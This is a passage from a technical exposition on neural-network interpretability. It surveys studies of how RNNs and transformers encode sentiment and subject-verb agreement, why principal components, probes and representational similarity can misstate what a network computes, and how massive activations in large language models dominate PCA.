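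Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for that gain. When they shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, their best network's accuracy fell by about 4%, close to the level of a bag-of-words model. They then measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, the network's sensitivity to the next word. The words with a large effect included expected ones such as "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning".

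After "not", the hidden state moves sideways off the line and returns gradually over five to ten words. While it is off the line, positive words raise the predicted sentiment less than usual or even lower it, and negative words lower it less than usual or even raise it. "Extremely" also moves the state off the line, but to a region where positive and negative words both have a stronger effect.

These excursions lay outside the first two principal components, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report that they found them only by studying J_inp. Based on the variance formula, the excursions probably add little to the total variance because few words trigger them and they fade within ten words. PCA was still useful once the researchers knew about the excursions. They collected only the states that follow modifier words, removed the direction of the line and ran a new PCA. Two components explained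 96.2% of the variance, with words like "not" in one part of the plane and words like "extremely" in another.

They also tested whether the explanation accounted for the networks' behaviour. In networks trained on a small artificial language with words for "not" and "extremely", removing the modifier directions from the response to the next word eliminated the modifier's effect. For real reviews, adding modifier effects to the bag-of-words classifier recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage.

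### When fixed points explain little

*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) extends the line result to more categories. It reports that networks choosing among N unordered categories store their evidence on a surface of N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories. The surface needs only N − 1 dimensions because only the categories' relative scores matter. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that classify what a user wants.

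Fixed points are less helpful for understanding a network whose activity has to keep changing. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained standard recurrent networks to imitate processes that switch at random between hidden states and emit one of three symbols at each step. The networks received only noise as input and had to turn it into sequences with the right statistics. Without noise, activity in the trained networks always ran to a single fixed point, rather than to a different one for each hidden state. With noise, a PCA showed the activity following closed orbits, lingering in some regions and crossing quickly between them.

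Linearising around the one fixed point reveals little about these orbits. Torre and colleagues instead restarted the network from many places along them and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed. This took more than eight steps in the slow regions and fewer than two in the crossings. In the zones between them, a small amount of noise could determine whether the network crossed.

In a 150-unit network imitating a process with two hidden states, the crossings between regions of activity were traced to two groups of three units, one group for each direction. Silencing a group kept the activity in its current region, and doubling the group's activity made the network overshoot the next region. Changing units outside these groups, as a control, did not stop the switching.

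Counting the slow regions in the orbits would also have given the wrong number of hidden states. For processes whose states form a chain, the networks did not add slow regions when the number of states rose from two to five. They represented the finer gradations through the angle between the orbit and the output weights, which a PCA of the hidden activations alone does not include.

Researchers have since found orbits in language models that apply the same block of transformer layers repeatedly before each prediction. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) plots the states of one such model along six principal components. For many tokens (words or pieces of words), the state settles at a fixed point, while for others it circles or keeps drifting. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each layer inside the block has its own orbit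 in an example where the state circles from one repetition to the next. The plots show how the states move, but they do not replace interventions like those of Torre and colleagues.

### Units that hold the subject's number

The second 2019 study, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), examined agreement, which Elman had also studied, in an LSTM that other researchers had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The network had two hidden layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

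They tested it on sentences such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "car". Each of these two nouns could be singular or plural, which gave four versions with 600 sentences each. Elman's agreement plots had varied the number of only the first noun. The network counted as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

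Lakretz and colleagues then fixed each unit's activation at zero, one unit at a time, and reran the tests. Only two of the 1,300 units, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance when zeroed, and this happened in the hard cases, where the two nouns differ in number.

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
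| the boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.)

Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones. To see how they work, Lakretz and colleagues averaged the units' values and gates at each position in the sentence. An LSTM unit stores a value C, which it updates and passes on by the rules

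C(t) = f(t) C(t−1) + i(t) C̃(t)
h(t) = o(t) tanh(C(t))

C̃ is a candidate for the new value, and the gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the unit keeps nearly all of its old value and the current word adds little to it.

Unit 988 follows this pattern closely. At a singular subject, i rises and the unit stores a strongly negative value. Through "near the cars", f stays high and i low, so the second noun does not overwrite it. The value remains when the network predicts the verb, and the unit's outgoing weights then favor singular verb forms. Unit 776 does the same for plurals. Setting either unit to zero hardly affects sentences with the other kind of subject, probably because the unit has stored little in them.

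The gates need a signal that a subject's verb has not yet appeared. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units from which they could predict each word's depth in the syntactic structure of its sentence. The activation of one of them, unit 1150, rises after the subject, stays high until the main verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and then drops. Its weights into the forget gates (f) of the two number units are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and those into the input gates (i) are 16 and 7 below it. While unit 1150 is high, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their stored values.

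The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units, because Lakretz and colleagues removed it only together with the other units that tracked sentence structure. Removing this group reduced accuracy on sentences with a second noun more than removing random sets of the same size, although in one of the five conditions the difference was just short of statistical significance.

The network also has a second, cruder way of tracking number. Removing any one unit had little effect on easy sentences like "the boy greets the guy", so the subject's number had to be available elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appears, then applied it at later words. In sentences whose nouns differ in number, the classifier was reliable for a few words but became systematically wrong at the second noun.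 By then, most of the network was representing that noun's number. They identified ten units that track the number of the latest noun, and removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences.

### What PCA would have shown

The sentiment networks encoded their prediction along a direction shared by many units, while the agreement network encoded the subject's number in two units. The subject matter does not explain the difference, since Lakretz and colleagues cite an earlier language model with a single unit for sentiment. To see the difference, one would have to look at each unit's weight in the component. A list of explained variances would not show it, because a single unit is also a direction, the one along its own axis, and rotating all the activation vectors would leave every percentage unchanged.

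A PCA of the agreement network could easily have given the wrong idea of how it works. Suppose that only twelve units vary just before the verb. Two follow the number of the subject and ten follow the number of the latest noun, each at +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Over the four versions of the sentence, the ten units have a total variance of 10 along one direction and the two have a variance of 2 along another. Component 1 then explains 83% of the variance and corresponds to the number of the latest noun. Component 2 explains 17% and corresponds to the number of the subject, which the verb depends on. Anyone who labelled component 1 "number" would expect the network to fail whenever the nouns differ in number, but the real network got about 90% of those sentences right.

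A trajectory would be misleading too. If one computes the component at the first noun, where all twelve units agree, a plural subject scores 12/√12 ≈ 3.5. After "the boys near the car", the ten units have switched to singular and the score is (2 − 10)/√12 ≈ −2.3, so the trajectory would cross to the singular side while the other two units still encode the plural.

The real layer has 650 units, and their activations also vary with the meaning of the words, their position and much else. If every unit had equal variance, the two number units would account for 0.3% of the total, and a PCA over ordinary text would be unlikely to give them their own component. Minimal pairs would work much better. Subtracting the activations for "the boy near the cars" from those for "the boys near the cars" cancels whatever depends only on the second noun, and in the twelve-unit example leaves only the two number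 units. Showing that the network uses them would still require an ablation.

The LSTM's design may encourage networks to store information in single units. Each unit has its own gates, so a network can preserve one unit's value while overwriting the others. To preserve a value stored along a direction spread over many units, the network would have to coordinate all their gates.

### Agreement in transformers

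A transformer can use attention to retrieve the subject's grammatical number from the subject's position when predicting the verb, so it does not need to carry that information through the words in between. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced this mechanism in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used pairs such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet" and measured how much more strongly the model predicted "is" than "are".

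They measured the necessity and sufficiency of a set of components. Necessity is the share of the preference that disappears when they replace the set's activations with averages. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards that of the other sentence when they copy in the other sentence's activations. A set of 18 units and one attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention block) scored 78% on necessity and 83% on sufficiency. Ten of the units respond to plural nouns at the subject's position, the head carries the subject's grammatical number to the position before the verb, and the other eight units influence the choice of verb there. The same set scored 73% and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia.

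A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output had about the same effect as the whole output, at 71% on both measures, and the other 255 dimensions had almost none. Yao and colleagues found this direction by training a search for one that would change the verb, a criterion that PCA does not use. So the model stores grammatical number in a few units at one stage and along one direction at another. Their circuit covers only the main route, and they chose some of its units by hand.

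The part of the model that handled agreement also changed during training. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, at first mainly through two heads in its last layer. By step 18,000 it relied mainly on a head two layers earlier, though its accuracy had hardly changed. A description of the activations at one point in training may therefore be wrong for the same model later, even if it behaves the same.

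Whether a network's information looks concentrated also depends on where one records it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 of the hundreds of thousands of units inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce its agreement behaviour almost perfectly. They needed about a hundred times as many coordinates when they used the MLP blocks' outputs instead. They suggest this is because the function inside the block acts on each unit separately, which gives the individual axes a meaning they lack in the output. The gates of an LSTM also act on each unit separately.

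Being able to read information from a transformer's activations is weak evidence that the transformer needs it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a test of small two-layer transformers trained on agreement. Some structural information was readable from their activations but unnecessary for the task. Blocking the single attention link from the verb position back to the subject made accuracy collapse in three training runs. In a fourth run, part of the information travelled by another route.

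The agreement mechanism also appears in languages other than English. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) copied the outputs of attention heads between prompts with different subjects in 29 languages. A given model tended to use the same heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. English, whose verbs change only in the third person singular, fell between these languages and those without agreement. The prompts asked directly for a verb's conjugation, so the heads may not play the same role in ordinary sentences.

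One of these studies, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), did compare its result with PCA. Schiffman looked for directions that both vary across inputs and affect the choice of verb, in six models from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each model, keeping only one direction in a late layer preserved agreement. Reversing the activations along that direction made the models prefer the wrong verb. In one example, after "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

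Removing the direction reduced agreement to below chance, probably because the second noun in these prompts always had the opposite number to the subject and its influence remained. For the comparison with PCA, Schiffman used prompts in which the two nouns varied independently. The first principal component failed at least one of two tests: preserving agreement when it was the only component kept, and destroying agreement when it was removed.

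## Small networks with known features: when variance misstates what is computed

Schiffman's comparison with PCA covered only agreement. A language model does many other things at once, and nobody has a full list of them, so it is hard to say how much of its computation the leading components capture. An experimenter can decide everything a small network has to compute and then check what PCA finds.

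In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) did this with networks that read a list of binary inputs and answer two unrelated questions about it. The easy question is whether one particular input is on, and the hard one is whether an odd number of four other inputs are on. Changing any one of the four changes the answer to the hard question, so no weighted sum of the inputs can give it. The remaining inputs are random noise.

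The networks had four hidden layers and no context units or attention, and they learned to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs. The last hidden layer had 64 units, and one output unit for each question took a weighted sum of their values. Both features therefore play the same role in that layer, and if variance measured importance, each should account for about the same share of the variance.

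### An easy feature and a hard one

To measure these shares, Lampinen and colleagues used regression to predict the activations from the value of each feature. For a feature that is present in a fraction *p* of the inputs, the share of variance it explains is

p(1 − p) |m₁ − m₀|² / total variance

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activation vectors with and without the feature. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a later discussion of the same experiments, put the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%.

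Each feature was present in half the inputs, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the average activations with and without the feature are √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. The output unit for the hard feature can compensate with weights 3.2 times as large, so the network can output both features equally accurately.

A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the hard feature's values mixed in both. The hard feature appears on the third component, so from this plot alone the network would seem to compute something very simple. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two, three or four easy features, the hard feature appeared one component later for each easy feature added.

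They also rebuilt the activations of one network from its leading components alone. With two components, the network answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question stayed at chance until the reconstruction included at least four. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in GPT-2, where keeping only high-variance directions ruins the predictions.

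Finally, they checked that the network used the directions they had measured. Adding or subtracting a multiple of m₁ − m₀ for one feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other feature, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change, as expected if the output weights along that direction are larger.

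### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One possible cause is the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and a linear readout could recover it with at least 98% accuracy even from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in variance explained, but the easy feature still explained more.

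The rest of the gap has to do with how a network can compute a nonlinear feature. A smaller version of the hard question, whether exactly one of two inputs A and B is on, shows the problem. A layer with two units can prepare the answer in at least two ways:

| A, B | Exactly one on? | Code 1: (at least one on, both on) | Code 2: (only A on, only B on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
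| 0, 1 | Yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | No | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The next layer gets the answer by subtracting the second unit from the first in code 1, or by adding the two units in code 2. If the four input patterns are equally common, the answer explains exactly a third of the variance in either code. The other two-thirds is variation between patterns that have the same answer, such as 0, 0 and 1, 1 in code 1. PCA puts that variation on the first component and the answer on the second, even though the two units do nothing except compute the answer. An easy feature, by contrast, explains all the variance of a unit that copies it.

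Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by predicting the activations from all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs, which captures any code that depends only on those inputs. A large gap remained when the networks had learned both features together, but it disappeared when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance. The two causes together therefore account for the difference in these networks.

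A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, the networks perfectly learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The rarer features still explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more training updates and so are learned earlier. But part of the difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a feature present in half the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. Even if both features moved the activations by the same distance, the rarer one would explain only 36% as much variance.

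For sequences, they trained transformers to read a string of letters and then give eight answers about it, one after another. They randomized the order of the answers in each of 128 data sets, so no type of question was always first. In the last layer before the output, features that the model had to report earlier explained more variance.

Another experiment used English sentences from a small grammar. In the activations just before the output, the identity of the noun in a given role explained much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because there are more nouns to choose from than grammatical numbers. If the same holds in language models, grammatical number will tend to explain a small share of the variance however well the model handles agreement.

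Simple features do not always get more variance, so one cannot correct for these effects by assuming that they do. The hard feature got slightly more variance in networks trained with certain optimisers and dropout, which switches off random units during training. One type of image network gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although it learned colour first. Colour got more variance than shape when the images contained other objects that the network had to ignore.

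### Representational similarity analysis

Variance also affects comparisons between networks. Two networks may have different numbers of units, and even if the numbers match, unit 5 in one need not correspond to unit 5 in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem in three steps:

1. Give both networks the same set of inputs and record the activation vectors.
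2. Within each network, calculate the distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

A high correlation means inputs close together in one network are also close together in the other. Sejnowski and Rosenberg made a similar comparison by eye when they found the same main branches in the trees of three NETtalk networks.

One feature can dominate the result of RSA. Suppose that a network stores an easy feature as ±3.16 along one direction and a hard feature as ±1 along an orthogonal direction, so that their variances are 10 and 1. Suppose also that there is one input for each of the four combinations of values. Inputs that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart, those that differ only in the easy feature are 6.32 apart, and those that differ in both are 6.63 apart. The correlation between these distances and those in a network that stores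 only the easy feature is 0.998, while the correlation with those in a network that stores only the hard feature is −0.45. RSA would suggest that the network storing both features computes only the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar even to each other, and in some cases looked more like networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs. Cosine distance gave much the same results.

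The two codes in the table above suggest why networks with the same hard task can look different. Code 1 gives the patterns 0, 1 and 1, 0 the same activations and puts 0, 0 far from 1, 1, while code 2 does the opposite. The distances between patterns in the two codes have a correlation of −0.79, although both layers compute the same function.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example in which the disagreement is unrelated to easy and hard features. Four units respond to a direction on a circle. Each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If they are north, east, south and west, each of those four inputs activates only one unit, so the activation vectors for north and east are perpendicular. If all the preferred directions are rotated by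 45 degrees, each input activates two units equally, and the cosine between the vectors for north and east becomes 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different things. A high score is better evidence that they share something, but they may share only the features with the most variance.

### Computing on encrypted values

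In these examples, a linear readout can still find every feature once one knows what to look for. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to argue that computation does not require features to be linearly readable at all. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first. Each step produces an encrypted value that decrypts to the result the same step would have given on the original data.

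A toy version of a scheme they cite works with whole numbers. Choose a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit (0 or 1), add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, take the remainder after division by 101 and check whether it is odd. For example:

- 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714
- 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 5 × 101 = 509

The sum of the encrypted values is 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11. This is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the correct answer to whether exactly one of the two bits is on. Their product, 363,426, leaves 28, which decrypts to 0, the correct answer to whether both are on. (The small random numbers grow with each step, and a real scheme has to stop them from exceeding the secret number.)

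Nearly all the variation among such encrypted values comes from the random multiples of 101. A PCA would show these multiples, and a cluster analysis would group values with similar multiples. Neither would reveal the bits, although every step of the calculation depends on them.

Homomorphic encryption proves only that a system can compute with information that is not visible in any simple pattern of its activity. Nobody suggests that networks learn to encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this kind of encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar constraints may push learned systems towards simpler codes. Researchers have to test a given network to find out whether its codes are readable.

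### Replacing a transformer with its leading components

A summary that leaves out some features may still reproduce a network's behaviour on the inputs used to make it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such a summary also does so on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. In the test, the transformers had to predict the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

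The models' method appeared to resemble one a person might write. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth, through attention, to find the latest bracket that is still open. The current position produces a vector called a query, each available position produces one called a key, and the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with the query get the most attention.

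Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries for 1,000 training strings. They found the leading directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and ran the model with every key and query projected onto those directions. In other versions, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a set of cluster centres, or restricted attention to the highest-scoring position.

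| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Reduced to leading directions | All attention on one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket patterns seen in training | 100% | Four of 32 dimensions give nearly 100% agreement with the original | Close agreement |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly 100% | Predictions differ considerably from the original | Close agreement |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | With eight dimensions, fails at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeds | Slightly more accurate than the original |

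The strings with familiar patterns were also shorter, at most 30 symbols, so length could have been the problem. But the reduced models also did worse on new patterns of up to 32 symbols. The clustered versions failed in similar ways.

The errors suggest that the reduction removed information that helps distinguish depths of the same parity. One of the leading directions separates odd depths from even ones, and the reduced models often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. For example, the correct bracket might score 9.0 on the leading directions and 0.5 on the rest, while a bracket two levels away scores 9.2 and 0. The full model would choose the correct bracket (9.5 against 9.2), but the reduced model would choose the other (9.2 against 9.0). If the string has no bracket two levels away, both models choose correctly, so losing the 0.5 doesn't change the choice.

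Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The training strings had no more than ten levels, so directions that distinguish greater depths may have had little variance among the vectors used for the reduction. If so, including deeper strings might help. Alternatively, the model may only weakly represent some of the features it needs for difficult strings, even when the data include such strings, as the two-feature networks did with their hard feature.

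The failure occurs only in some tests. In transformers trained on Java code, reducing the keys and queries of one attention head at a time to fewer dimensions did more damage on other programming languages than on Java. The worst case was a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. With 16 dimensions, the reduced model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in other languages. There was no such gap on more deeply nested Java, or in a test where a model had to use a familiar verb in new combinations.

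Activations on familiar inputs can also help predict how a model will treat new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of one bracket type. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other required correct nesting. A string like ")(" satisfies only the first, so the models' judgements of such strings showed which rule each had learned.

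In some models, attention on the familiar strings separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when Li and colleagues removed the attention heads responsible, they found that some types of head had made models less likely to follow the rule. The attention pattern therefore helped predict whether a model followed the rule, but was not a simple cause of it. To know that the pattern was a reliable predictor, they needed many models whose behaviour on new strings they had already measured.

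### Combining decoding with intervention

The features that dominate the variance in these networks do affect the output, and Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that analysing activations is pointless. They treat a pattern of activity as a representation if one can reliably decode the information from it and if changing it changes the network's behaviour as expected.

Decoding alone can mislead in the opposite direction from PCA, by favouring directions with hardly any variance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why. A probe is a linear readout fitted to the activations, and its weight on a principal component is

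w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. In ordinary regression λ is 0. A component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a variance of 0.0001 and a stray covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

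Emneby and colleagues tested this on the transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues had trained on the Mess3 process. The ordinary probe decoded the belief state with an error of 0.00009, against 0.004 for a probe with a penalty. They then shifted the activations along each probe's directions and compared the model's predictions with those that the new belief implied. The error was 0.214 for the ordinary probe and 0.002 for the penalized one. The probe that decoded better had found directions that the model hardly used. They chose the penalty by how well it did on this same test, but that choice can't easily explain a hundredfold difference.

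The result also shows that the transformer uses its belief states, at least to predict the next symbol. The directions that worked had high variance, so variance can be a clue to importance even though it does not measure it.

A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but it may not show what the direction does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a comparison with neuroscience, where silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but a bird with permanent damage there recovers. The immediate effect therefore reflects both what the region does and how the rest of the brain reacts. They recommend stating the proposed role in advance and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. The two-feature experiment included a simple version of this check, since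 moving the activations along one feature's direction left the answers about the other feature unchanged.

Even a convincing set of interventions may miss part of the computation. Researchers usually use PCA, clusters or regressions to choose what to change, so they never test a feature that these methods don't reveal. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking how much of it the known directions account for. In the two-feature network, this check would show that something was still missing, because changing the first two components had no effect on the answers to the hard question.

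## Large transformers: one component that holds most of the variance

The hidden layers that Elman and Lampinen's group analysed had 70 and 64 units, respectively. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, has 8,192 values at each position in its residual stream. The number of entries in the covariance matrix is the square of the width, so it grows from 4,900 for Elman's network to about 67 million for Llama-3.1-70B.

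A covariance matrix with 67 million entries still takes little memory or computing time. At eight bytes per entry, it fills about half a gigabyte. Computing it from 50,000 activation vectors, one for each token in a short book, takes about 3.4 trillion multiplications. Finding the eigenvectors takes a few trillion more, and a modern graphics processor can do both in seconds or minutes.

In the middle layers of many large transformers, the first principal component holds more than 90% of the variance, and nearly all of that comes from a few enormous values at a few positions.

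### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An activation counts as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at a middle layer of this model, and at most four are massive. They always lie in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

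The massive activations hardly depend on the text. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of typical values did no harm, and neither did replacing each massive activation with its average. The model therefore needs the massive activations but not their small variations, so they work like constants.

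Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where they come from. One or two blocks near the start of the model, usually MLP blocks, write the huge values into the residual stream. The values stay there until a few blocks near the end add roughly the same amounts with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the early block gives each massive coordinate a value of about

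λ (s · h)²

where h is the rescaled vector that enters the block, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large number. Only tokens whose vectors line up with s get an enormous value. The first token does so because it can attend only to itself, which means that the early attention blocks transform it in the same way in every text. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

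What triggers the huge values may differ between models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of the vector entering the block controls whether they appear. It also reports that an assumption behind another recent explanation held approximately in only one of six models.

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier positions, even when none of them holds anything useful. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call a sink. Before each block, the model rescales every vector to a fixed length. If two coordinates are thousands of times larger than the others, the rescaled vector is nearly the same every time, and heads can learn to put their spare weight on it.

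Sinks do not require massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters and found that adding a second rescaling step, at the output of each block, reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Their measure of sinks barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%), and the model predicted text slightly better. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another design, which multiplies the output of attention by a learned gate. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the best version reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. Researchers therefore need to check whether a given model has massive activations.

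### What one outlier does to the components

Suppose that we add a fifth vector, (0, 100), to the four-word example from the first section. The average of unit 2 rises from 0 to 20 and its variance from 5 to 1,604. Unit 1 has a variance of 4, and the covariance is 2.4. The eigenvalues now satisfy

(4 − λ)(1604 − λ) = 2.4²

which gives about 1,604 and 4. The first component takes 99.8% of the variance and points along unit 2, less than a tenth of a degree off. The outlier scores 80 on it, and the four words score between −23 and −17, so a plot would show them as one small clump. The second component is almost exactly unit 1, which cannot separate singulars from plurals. The directions for part of speech and number have both disappeared from the analysis, though none of the four words has moved.

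Centring does not help, because the outlier shifts the mean towards itself. All four words point away from the outlier when measured from the new mean. The singular noun and the plural verb, which had a cosine of −1, now have a cosine of 0.96.

Variance is so sensitive to outliers because it adds up squares. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a bound for vectors that have not had their mean subtracted. Let M be the squared length of the outlier and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. The outlier's own direction already captures M, so the best single direction must capture at least

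M / (M + R)

of the total squared length. If the first token's vector is 14 times as long as each of the 99 that follow, this is 196/(196 + 99), or 66%. If it is 100 times as long, the share is at least 99%.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured the ratio of 14 in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In the Llama model, the first vector had a length of about 594 through most of the middle layers, with no variation across eight prompts. All eight began with the same start-of-text token, which cannot attend to anything after it. A component that points along this vector therefore shows which position is first but gives no information about what the text says.

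Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing what the first MLP block adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. No massive activation formed, and the activations stayed spread over more directions in the later layers. They also followed two Pythia models through training and found that the long first vector appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000.

Researchers had found a similar problem with cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five coordinates dominated the cosines in GPT-2 and three other transformers. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average cosine between random words. Other coordinates had more influence on the models' predictions than the ones that dominated the cosines.

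### First-component shares in ten models

Delisle and Tan (2026) show most clearly how much of the variance this takes up in practice, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They analysed a middle layer of each of ten models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-3.1-70B, on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They subtracted the mean of all five million vectors and computed the components from the first 50,000.

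They did this step in double precision, which matters more here than it did for Elman. In Qwen-2.5-7B the first component held 99.9% of the variance. The other 3,583 components held the remaining 0.1%, an average of about three ten-millionths of the total each. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so its rounding errors could be as large as these components.

The lowest share among the ten models was 70%, in Gemma-2-9B. Delisle and Tan also measured every layer of Pythia-160M, along with three copies of the model that had random weights:

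| Layer | First component, trained | First component, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (the initial code for the token) | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| 11 (last) | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After the final rescaling | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

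In Kolen's network, clusters appeared without any training. The dominant component here is absent from the untrained control, so it is clearly a product of training. This does not show that it reflects language, because training also produces structure that has little to do with the content of the text.

Dropping the first position seems an obvious remedy, but it works only in some models. Delisle and Tan refitted the components on different sets of tokens:

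| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
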